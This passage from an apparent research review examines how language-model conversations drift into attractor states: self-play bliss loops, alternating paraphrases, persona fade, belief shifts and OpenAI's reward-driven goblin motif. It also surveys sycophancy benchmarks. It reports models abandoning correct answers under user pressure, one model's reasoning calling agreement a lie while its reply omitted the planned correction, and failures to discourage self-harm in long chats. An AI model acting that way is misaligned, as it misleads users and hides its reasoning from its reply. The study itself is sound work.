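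This resembles a conversation that keeps returning to one theme before it settles into repeating a fixed phrase. However, Duan and colleagues traced the groups in runs that ended in an exact loop. In other runs, a model may often return to an idea for a while and then move on.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Copying cannot explain the alternating paraphrases that Wang and colleagues found. In their basic experiment, the model reads only the latest version of the sentence, so it cannot copy the version from two rounds earlier. The experiment covered 1,000 English sentences and eight models from the GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. A smaller test in Chinese, with four models, gave similar cycles.

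The likely reason is that each form is the model's most probable rewording of the other, so "In this way" becomes "In this manner" in one round and changes back in the next. Wang and colleagues tested this using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Over successive rounds, each new version became easier to predict from the previous one. The previous version also became easier to predict from the new one, until prediction was nearly as easy in both directions.

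As further support, the two-step cycle became a three-step cycle when the model also saw the previous version and had to produce something different from both. Other tasks where a text can easily return to its earlier form also produced cycles, including polishing, clarifying and making informal text formal. On 300 longer passages, the periodicity scores for these tasks and for translation ranged from 0.65 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect two-step cycle. Translation there and back is a weak example because the task itself makes the language alternate.

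Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| More randomness in choosing tokens | Versions differed more, but the cycle remained; still more randomness produced nonsense |
| One of four prompts chosen at random each round | Cycle remained |
| Four different models taking turns | Cycle remained |
| A prompt demanding varied grammar and syntax | Score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
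| Synonyms substituted in 5% of the text after each round | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Words swapped in 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |

The cycle continued when models took turns, which suggests that these models tend towards much the same wordings. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B with each round. The edits come close to testing whether the pattern returns after a disturbance, and small changes of vocabulary had little effect on it.

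The way Wang and colleagues selected outputs makes the cycles look stronger than they might otherwise. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and they passed the most probable one to the next. This favours predictable wording and probably cancels some of the effect of added randomness. When they chose a random candidate instead, the cycles weakened.

### What the instruction contributes

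Whether text settles also depends on the model's task. Tacheny ran two loops of 50 steps with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

The rewriting loop settled into one cluster of sentences from about step 21. The average similarity between successive sentences was above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In the negation loop, the average was below 0.5, no cluster formed, and the text soon had little to do with music.

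Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls whether a loop converges. The two prompts did lead to different behaviour, but partly because one asks for small changes and the other for large ones. The experiment also used only one starting sentence, so it can't show that different starts lead to the same place. Tacheny saw no alternation like the one Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Tacheny's score is based on meaning, so it would probably treat "In this way" and "In this manner" as the same state.

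*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used many more starting points. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps, with five runs for each combination of text, task and model. Six models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

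To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating this rule leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call that point the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. For example, suppose that texts that start with a positivity of 0 end at 0.4, and texts that start at 0.5 stay at 0.5. Then I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8.

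Attractors were strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and fell quickly to almost zero. More randomness strengthened the attractors in the two more constrained tasks, perhaps because it let the model depart further from the original text.

These strengths do not distinguish a self-sustaining pattern from a default, since a model whose output did not depend on the text at all would have a perfect strength of 1. Open-ended tasks may score highly because the model's later output can depend little on its starting point.

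Fitting a straight line can also miss attractors. In the toy model of strong feedback, conversations end near 0.02 or 0.98 depending on where they start. With evenly spread starting points, a line fitted to those endings has a slope of about 1.4, and this method would find no attractor. The problem may matter in practice, because positivity ended up with two peaks for both Llama models.

The chains are better evidence that small changes accumulate. In most cases, the texts after many steps differed measurably from those after one step, especially in the more open tasks. On one task, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic.

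### Why these themes and not others?

Feedback can keep a pattern going, but it does not explain why Claude Opus 4 drifted into mysticism while GPT-5.2 wrote procedures. Scott Alexander's answer on Astral Codex Ten is that a slight bias builds up. He compares this to an experiment in which Gene Kogan had ChatGPT regenerate a photograph hundreds of times, and the people in it gradually turned into monstrous caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects that the model has a slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one picture.

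In Claude's case, he thinks Anthropic trained the model to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and it ended up playing a character who is "kind of a hippie". Such a character would bring up consciousness a little more often than most. If he is right, the theme should grow gradually, a concrete task should hold it back, and single replies should show a small lean in the same direction. The last prediction is the most useful because researchers could measure the lean first and then check whether it predicts how extended conversations end, whereas gradual growth alone would fit several other explanations.

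In the essay *the void*, Nostalgebraist argues that the assistant character is underspecified and that the model fills it in from its training text. Alexander considers this an especially good partial explanation. Ko and Geiping connect it to the idea that, without a human to respond to, the character moves towards whatever behaviour training reinforced most.

This could explain where Alexander's small bias comes from, so the two accounts are compatible. If gaps in the character cause the pattern, a more complete description of the character should weaken the pattern, and different post-training should change it. A human partner should also weaken it, though in the MATS survey, Grok still escalated when one copy played a human user. The account is hard to refute because almost any pattern a model settles into will resemble something in its training text.

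A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, places more emphasis on the conversation itself, suggesting that each exchange may make the talk simpler, more confident, more self-referential or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" is simple, confident and hard to contradict, so two agreeable speakers might end up there whatever their biases. If so, most models should end in much the same way. The rising agreement in Ko and Geiping's debates fits this explanation, but the different endings do not. The conversation format may push models towards agreement and closure, while each model's habits determine the form these take.

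Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also invented rituals together and finished by exchanging symbols. This counts against one explanation considered in the same post, that the bliss state is a failure in which identical copies lose track of who is who. If that were the cause, the effect should be much weaker between different models.

### Do models fall back on their pre-training?

The MATS survey raises another possibility. A conversation between two assistants with no task is unlike the chats used in post-training, so the model may stop behaving like an assistant and return to how it behaved after pre-training, when it just continued text and easily fell into repetition. If so, the loops should look like the output of a pre-trained model, and later training should make little difference to them.

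The survey tested this on OLMo, whose developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OLMo's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good ones. The survey ran the same open-ended self-play at several checkpoints, with five conversations, or "seeds", for each.

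| Checkpoint | What the two copies wrote |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Repeated lists of safety policies, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Exact two-reply loops in every seed |
| After preference training | Varied text, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed discussions of physics, gene editing and the vampire squid |
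| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Near-wordless "zen" exchanges in 4 of 5 seeds |

The loops at step 6,000 are evidence against a simple return to pre-training behaviour, because they consisted of stock assistant phrases, a style the model had learned in fine-tuning. In one loop, the two copies kept sending each other the same paragraph, which began "You're very welcome!" and ended by asking what was on the other's mind. If the model had simply reverted to its pre-training behaviour, there would be no obvious reason for it to get stuck on its most assistant-like sentences.

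The later checkpoints also show that post-training affects which pattern appears. All of them descend from the same pre-trained model, yet their conversations went from exact loops to varied text and then to leaf emoji and lines such as "(Just being. Together.)". Pre-training may still supply the general tendency to copy, while post-training determines what there is to copy and how easily the model moves on to something new. Running the same test on OLMo before any post-training would help to separate the two effects.

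Five conversations per checkpoint is a very small sample. If the conversations are independent, a result of 4 out of 5 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%, and 5 out of 5 is consistent with a rate as low as 48%. The finished OLMo models showed no single signature pattern, so the zen phase may have been brief or partly due to chance. The differences in style between checkpoints are large enough to take seriously, but they come from one family of models and need to be replicated.

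### Does the model prefer the state?

The most disputed explanation is that a model enters the bliss state because it prefers that state. When Anthropic showed Claude transcripts of these conversations, Claude described them as positive and joyous and wrote that they should continue. A commenter on *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* argued that this nearly settles the question in favour of preference.

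The post's author disagreed, and doubted that Claude has much insight into its own workings. Calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it, and Claude would probably call many other kinds of conversation joyous too. The author also suspected that, when given a choice, Claude favours useful work, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. If so, a preference would not explain why two copies of Claude with complete freedom end up exchanging blessings.

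Copies of Claude Opus 4 that were free to leave a conversation typically did so before the bliss state began, whereas a model that preferred that state should stay long enough to reach it. This is stronger evidence than Claude's comments because it concerns what the model did, though a preference might still develop later in a conversation. Researchers could test for a preference by letting the model choose between continuing towards bliss and doing something else it usually chooses. If it sometimes gave up the alternative, that would suggest a preference rather than a bias in the text, which should cause drift only when nothing else is going on.

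## How do repeated prompts and motifs shift a model's behaviour?

A single message about the sea rarely changes how a chatbot writes, but after thirty messages full of tides, lighthouses and drowned sailors, it may use sea imagery even to describe a tax return. The model's own replies can reinforce this style (see the previous section), but the user's messages alone may be enough to cause the shift.

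### Context as evidence

A model trained to predict every kind of text must use the context to infer which kind comes next. If a page opens with a list of ingredients, the rest is probably a recipe. In a chat, the context is also evidence about the character who is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A forum post about their proposal, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, explains that this leaves a range of possible Assistants and the conversation history or system prompt can affect which one appears.

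Evidence is easiest to combine as log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add together. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean less than 50%.

Suppose that a model's log-odds of replying in a nautical style start at −4 and that each message about the sea adds 0.8. These numbers are invented. After N such messages, the chance of a nautical reply is:

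chance = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 0.8N))

| Messages about the sea | Log-odds | Chance of a nautical reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 3 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 4 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 98% |

Every message carries the same weight, but the first raises the chance by about 2 percentage points and the fifth by 19. Accumulated evidence alone can produce almost no change at first and then a rapid one, which could look to someone reading the transcript as though the conversation had fallen into an attractor. The chance depends only on how many related messages are in the context, so deleting all ten would bring it back to 2%.

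The toy model of feedback in the first section also used an S-shaped curve, but its input was the style of the previous reply. Here the model's replies have no influence. In a real conversation they probably have some, so deleting the user's messages would undo only part of the change. If five nautical replies stayed in the context and each had as much influence as a user message, the chance of another nautical reply would still be 50%.

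### How fast do examples add up?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this account on real models. They filled the context with exchanges in which the user asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the model answered yes or no as a particular persona would. Then they asked about a new statement and measured how likely the model was to answer as that persona would. The models rarely adopt any of the five main personas by default, which included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers used between 0 and 128 examples, with 100 random sequences at each length.

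Their formula has the same form as the nautical example, with two additions:

log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The discount α, when between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The last term describes activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations. In that term, m is the steering strength, and a is how strongly the model responds to it. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the context contains, so it has the same effect as changing b.

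The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds reach 0, which happens at:

N* = (−(b + am)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

When b = −4 and γ = 0.8, with no discount or steering, N* is 5, as in the table. A discount of α = 0.5 raises N* to 25 and increases the number of messages needed to reach 98% from 10 to 100.

The measured curves had the predicted shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at about 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, and at 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

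The test behind these impressive correlations was easier than it may sound. For the main results, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others, over the same range of context lengths, so the results do not show that a curve fitted to 20 examples would predict behaviour at 100. The formula also describes averages over many sequences, so a single conversation may change more erratically. Every example pointed unambiguously to one persona, whereas people digress, repeat themselves and mention a motif only in passing.

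Some effects of context don't look like weighing evidence. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a statement to the context disturbed the probability of a model's original answer whether the statement was true or false. Even a statement agreeing with the model's original opinion, or a copy of its earlier answer, affected how consistently it kept that opinion. Evidence for an answer should only make that answer more likely, so something cruder, such as copying or distraction, probably contributes.

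### What happens as the context grows?

In ordinary use, a context fills with debates, documents and search results rather than series of examples. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. In the discussions, another model argued against them for up to ten rounds on moral dilemmas and questions of safety. In the reading task, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. In the research task, the models searched for material themselves. The table shows the percentage of stated opinions that changed.

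| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The share of answers that changed after reading overstates how far the texts moved the models in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers, but its net movement towards the politics of the text was only 4.5 percentage points, for conservative and progressive texts alike. Many of the changes must have gone the other way, and some may be ordinary variation between sampled replies.

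More context did not always produce more change. When Geng and colleagues varied the number of persuasion rounds from 2 to 10 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off. But their choices in practical tasks, such as which kind of restaurant to book, kept changing as the conversation grew. When models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of a conservative text, longer reading generally produced larger shifts. Progressive texts had their effect early or not at all, perhaps because most of the models' answers were already progressive.

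Geng and colleagues tested which sentences changed a model's opinions by blanking out those most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4's opinions still changed in 83–90% of cases after conservative texts, compared with 90% when it read the full text. This suggests that the general slant of a text can matter more than its arguments on a specific subject. Repeated messages about one subject might similarly affect replies about another. DeepSeek V3.1's results were less clear. The share of its opinions that changed fell from 16.7% to 6.7% with 200 sentences blanked out, but that is a difference of only three answers out of 30.

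Other studies also suggest that content matters more than length. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should have corrected or questioned them. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly lowered it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, describes 80,433 trials that Prasad ran on six models. Sycophancy depended much more on whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction than on how long it was, and length had a reliable effect only in the smaller models.

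Length and content are harder to separate in real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models answered the user's messages at successive points in these transcripts, but their answers were not added to the context. When the history included 350 more messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

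The new models might have been copying the old chatbot's behaviour, so Moore and colleagues also controlled for how often that behaviour had already appeared in the transcript. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-related behaviour, such as romantic talk, by about 6. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. But they came from the same troubled conversations, so they added relevant content as well as length. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and these conversations may differ from the rest in other ways.

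### Which character is speaking?

The same claims can affect a model very differently depending on who seems to be making them. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the AI discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

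The scripts mainly changed the model's answers on the subjects they covered. After the chakra script, its accuracy on yes/no questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. After the consciousness script, its accuracy on questions about its own experience fell from 86% to 36%, where the correct answer was to deny having such experience. But its accuracy on general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, fell only from 99% to 95%.

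Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activations that separated true answers from false ones when the context was empty. By the end of either script, the direction had reversed for questions on the script's subject, so that false answers looked "factual". A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness produced a similar reversal, so the effect did not depend on the model having written the earlier replies itself.

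In another script, two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped each time the model switched sides. A cue about which character speaks next can therefore outweigh pages of earlier text, and the quick reversals are evidence against a state that resists disturbance. Science fiction stories, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much weaker effects. The researchers used only a few conversations, and a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters changed little.

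### How long does an assigned persona last?

A developer who wants a particular character usually describes it once, in the system prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The longest dialogues reached 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, well within each model's context window.

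In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and tastes or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. Another language model rated how well each reply matched the character's knowledge and style and whether it stayed in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when the user asked for ordinary help. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the assigned character and towards those of the same model with no persona.

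The evidence account explains why the persona faded in ordinary tasks, because each request for a recipe makes the exchange look more like a normal assistant chat. It explains the interviews less well, because the questions kept inviting role-play and the model's in-character replies accumulated, which should have strengthened the persona. The persona may have faded there because an instruction loses influence as more text separates it from the latest message, or because post-training pulls the model back towards its default character. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customers, similarly warns about describing a persona only once and describes plans to test reminders during the conversation.

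### Can one question map a model's states?

Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* used a single probe question, about which part of DeepSeek V3 felt most alive, to find out which states different conversations leave the model in. Bricknell chose the 1,000 longest conversations in LMSYS, a public collection of chats, assuming that long conversations were more likely to lead to unusual states.

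Bricknell converted the answers into embeddings, compressed these to 50 dimensions and applied four methods for choosing the number of clusters. All four methods gave five clusters, but they used the same compressed data, so any distortion from the compression would have affected them all.

A simple classifier could often predict an answer's cluster from the conversation alone. Bricknell trained it on a random half of the conversations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 20 times. The average kappa was 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the five clusters were equally common, that would mean choosing the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

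This prediction is consistent with an attractor, because a conversation's starting point should help predict where it ends. It is equally consistent with a one-off prompting effect, which the clusters suggest. About a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, and Bricknell links these to a cluster of "sensual / embodied" answers. Another cluster consisted of answers in languages other than English, which Bricknell had not translated. These clusters may reflect only the subject and language of the text DeepSeek had just read.

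The probe's wording may also have created some of the clusters. Asking the model to express whatever it is feeling "in its most raw form" invites a poetic self-description, and there may be only a few common ways to write one. A commenter proposed repeating the experiment with very different probes, such as "Describe your current processing state" or a request for a single word or image without explanation. If the clusters disappeared, they would be specific to the combination of conversation and question, not to the model in general. Another commenter asked whether ordinary text followed by the same probe would produce the same clusters.

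### Motifs that come from training

A motif can also recur because training has made it more likely in every conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%.

Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward it had used to train this personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them.

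The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which rewarded answers contained creature words, the model produced more such answers, and some of these were used for further training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often.

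This loop resembles a conversation in which a model builds on its own earlier output, but it runs through the model's weights, so the tendency remains even if a user deletes every goblin from the transcript or starts a new chat. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

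Training and related messages can also combine to produce a motif. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, training changes the starting log-odds b, and related messages add evidence. If training raised b from −4 to −2.4 in the nautical example, the first reply would have an 8% chance of showing the style instead of 2%, and the chance would reach 50% after three messages instead of five. OpenAI's published counts cover all conversations together, so they don't show whether one mention of a goblin made another more likely in the same chat.

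## Does user feedback push a model into lasting agreement?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically and still held this position at turn 9, but it agreed with the user at turn 12. Its written reasoning had described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

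After a concession like this, the context contains the user's objections and the model's statement that the user is right. Both could make further agreement more likely. If the user then thanks the model for agreeing, that adds more agreement to the context.

But a model that agrees turn after turn may only be yielding to each new push from the user. A study in which the user keeps pushing until the last turn cannot distinguish this from a lasting change. The best evidence is how the model behaves after the user stops pushing or asks a neutral question, and most studies of sycophancy end before that point.

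### Factual and social sycophancy

In factual sycophancy, a model accepts a false claim or gives up a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive" for a change from a correct answer to a wrong one under pressure, and "progressive" for the reverse.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "social sycophancy" for a model's excessive preservation of the user's "face", the positive self-image that people try to maintain. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) lists three forms: validating the user's feelings and views, answering vaguely instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem without question. Cheng and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models affirmed behaviour that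 the forum had judged inappropriate in 42% of cases.

Current models resist some kinds of pressure far better than others. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off. In each four-turn conversation, the model answered a question, and then the user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the final turn, excluding conversations in which they agreed from the start.

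| What the user pushed | Adopted at the final turn |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The models mostly gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve. Among the harder puzzles, they conceded in 35.5% of conversations about those they couldn't solve and 3.5% of conversations about those they solved reliably. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna maximum reasoning, neither conceded on any puzzle. On personal choices, reasoning reduced Claude's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed around 90%.

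Some of this selective agreement may be reasonable. A model that can't solve a puzzle has some reason to listen to a user who seems sure of the answer. A personal choice has no single correct answer, so endorsing one isn't necessarily an error. Models also differ in which topics they give way on. On contested policy, Grok 4.3 adopted the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%.

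### When do models give way?

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, an early multi-turn benchmark. Hong and colleagues tested 17 models in three kinds of five-turn conversation. In debates, the user only repeated that they disagreed. In the other two kinds, the user defended a stereotype or a false belief with tactics such as personal anecdotes and claims that many others agreed. The researchers measured the average number of turns before a model abandoned the position it should have kept.

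In debates, OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for 4.97 of 5 turns and GPT-4o for 4.67, while the small Qwen 2.5 7B managed only 0.83. The stronger models gave in sooner on false beliefs, where the best of them, DeepSeek R1, held its position for 3.21 turns.

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' accuracy changed after one, three and seven follow-up messages. The messages criticised the model's answer, asked whether it was sure, cited other people's opinions or stated a wrong answer as fact. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy under critical feedback fell from 29.3% after one follow-up to 6.0% after three and 5.1% after seven. Claude Haiku's fell from 76.7% to 30.2% by the seventh.

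Llama's accuracy levelled off at about half of what random guessing among ten options would give, so the feedback was steering it away from correct answers, not just confusing it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models anchor on their earlier mistakes. The plateau fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the model gave in to each new message regardless of its earlier mistakes. The follow-ups never stopped, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

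Tang and colleagues applied pressure for longer in SPINE, where another language model plays a mistaken user for up to 25 turns. It reads each reply and chooses its next argument from 24 tactics. A judge model scores how firmly the tested model holds the correct position and records a collapse if the tested model asserts the false belief as a general truth. On 100 questions with a false premise, between turn 5 and turn 25 the share of conversations that had collapsed rose from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 42% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 50% to 92% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 51% to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions built around a stereotype, the share that had collapsed by turn 25 ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62% for Gemini.

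Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and these numbers support that. But the numbers don't show that pressure accumulates, because a running total of collapses would rise even if every objection had the same small chance of success. The share of conversations that hadn't yet collapsed but did so in each stretch of turns is a better measure of whether pressure accumulates. The next table gives this share for false premises, calculated from the published rates and excluding conversations in which the model was wrong at turn 1.

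| Turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 23% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| 6–10 | 27% | 34% | 52% | 86% |
| 11–15 | 15% | 21% | 38% | 43% |
| 16–20 | 11% | 7% | 33% | 25% |
| 21–25 | 17% | 7% | 20% | 0% |

Only Gemini became clearly more likely to concede after the first few objections, and by turn 11 only seven of its conversations remained without a concession. In later turns, the other models conceded in a smaller share of their remaining conversations. This may be because models concede the easiest questions early, leaving those on which they are most certain. Pressure could therefore still build up within a single conversation, but these totals do not show it.

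Yang and colleagues found that an even larger share of the changes came at the start. Of the conversations in which a model had adopted the user's answer by the end, 84.0% first showed the change after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third.

Yang and colleagues' near-zero rate for checkable facts seems to contradict the high collapse rates in SPINE, but the two studies used different questions and different kinds of user. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The results for emotional appeals also differ. In SPINE, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional tactic, compared with 26.2% of turns overall, whereas Yang and colleagues found emotional wording slightly less effective than plain repetition. SPINE's simulated user chose its tactic each time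 and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. Yang and colleagues fixed the wording in advance, so their comparison is the better test of its effect.

### Does one concession lead to the next?

Several results suggest that a model that has given in to a user has only a weak tendency to stay in agreement, at least in short conversations. If concessions reinforce themselves, this tendency should appear.

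Yang and colleagues found that, in about a fifth of the conversations where a model endorsed the user's answer, it had withdrawn the endorsement by the final turn, even though the user was still pushing. Withdrawals were more common when the user's mood changed partway through, with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 taking back more than half of their earlier concessions. Claude endorsed 85% of personal choices when the user was joyful and 30% one turn later, when the user had become despairing. It evidently responded more to the user's latest state than to its own previous reply.

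In SPINE, a fall in how firmly a model held its position did not reliably predict a later collapse. Models that resisted pressure better overall were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession. But each conversation ended at the first full collapse, so the benchmark does not show whether a model would recover after giving in completely.

SYCON-Bench counts how often a model changes sides, up to a maximum of 4 over five turns. A model that gave way once and stayed there would score 1. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.63 in debates, so it was going back and forth. It may have been yielding each time rather than recovering its independence. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the debating user repeats the same generic disagreement in every round. Once the model has adopted the user's position, "I do not agree with your argument" seems to object to that position, so an agreeable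 model will change sides again. A model that always yields could alternate for as long as the user repeats the sentence. That would look like a limit cycle, but the user's messages would be driving it.

### What happens after the pressure stops?

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested for lasting agreement in seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. For each question, the user argued for one fixed wrong answer over several turns, moving from a weak suggestion to strong insistence. The user then asked the model to ignore the earlier preference and answer only from factual knowledge.

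Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after this request with its probability when nobody had applied any pressure:

hysteresis gap = P(wrong answer after pressure and reset) − P(same wrong answer without pressure)

In physics, a system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. A gap of 0 would mean the pressure had no lasting effect. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer for four of the models.

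| Model | Benchmark | No pressure | Under pressure | After reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 16.6% | 89.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 7.6% | 93.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% |
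| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 10.5% | 82.6% | 35.2% |
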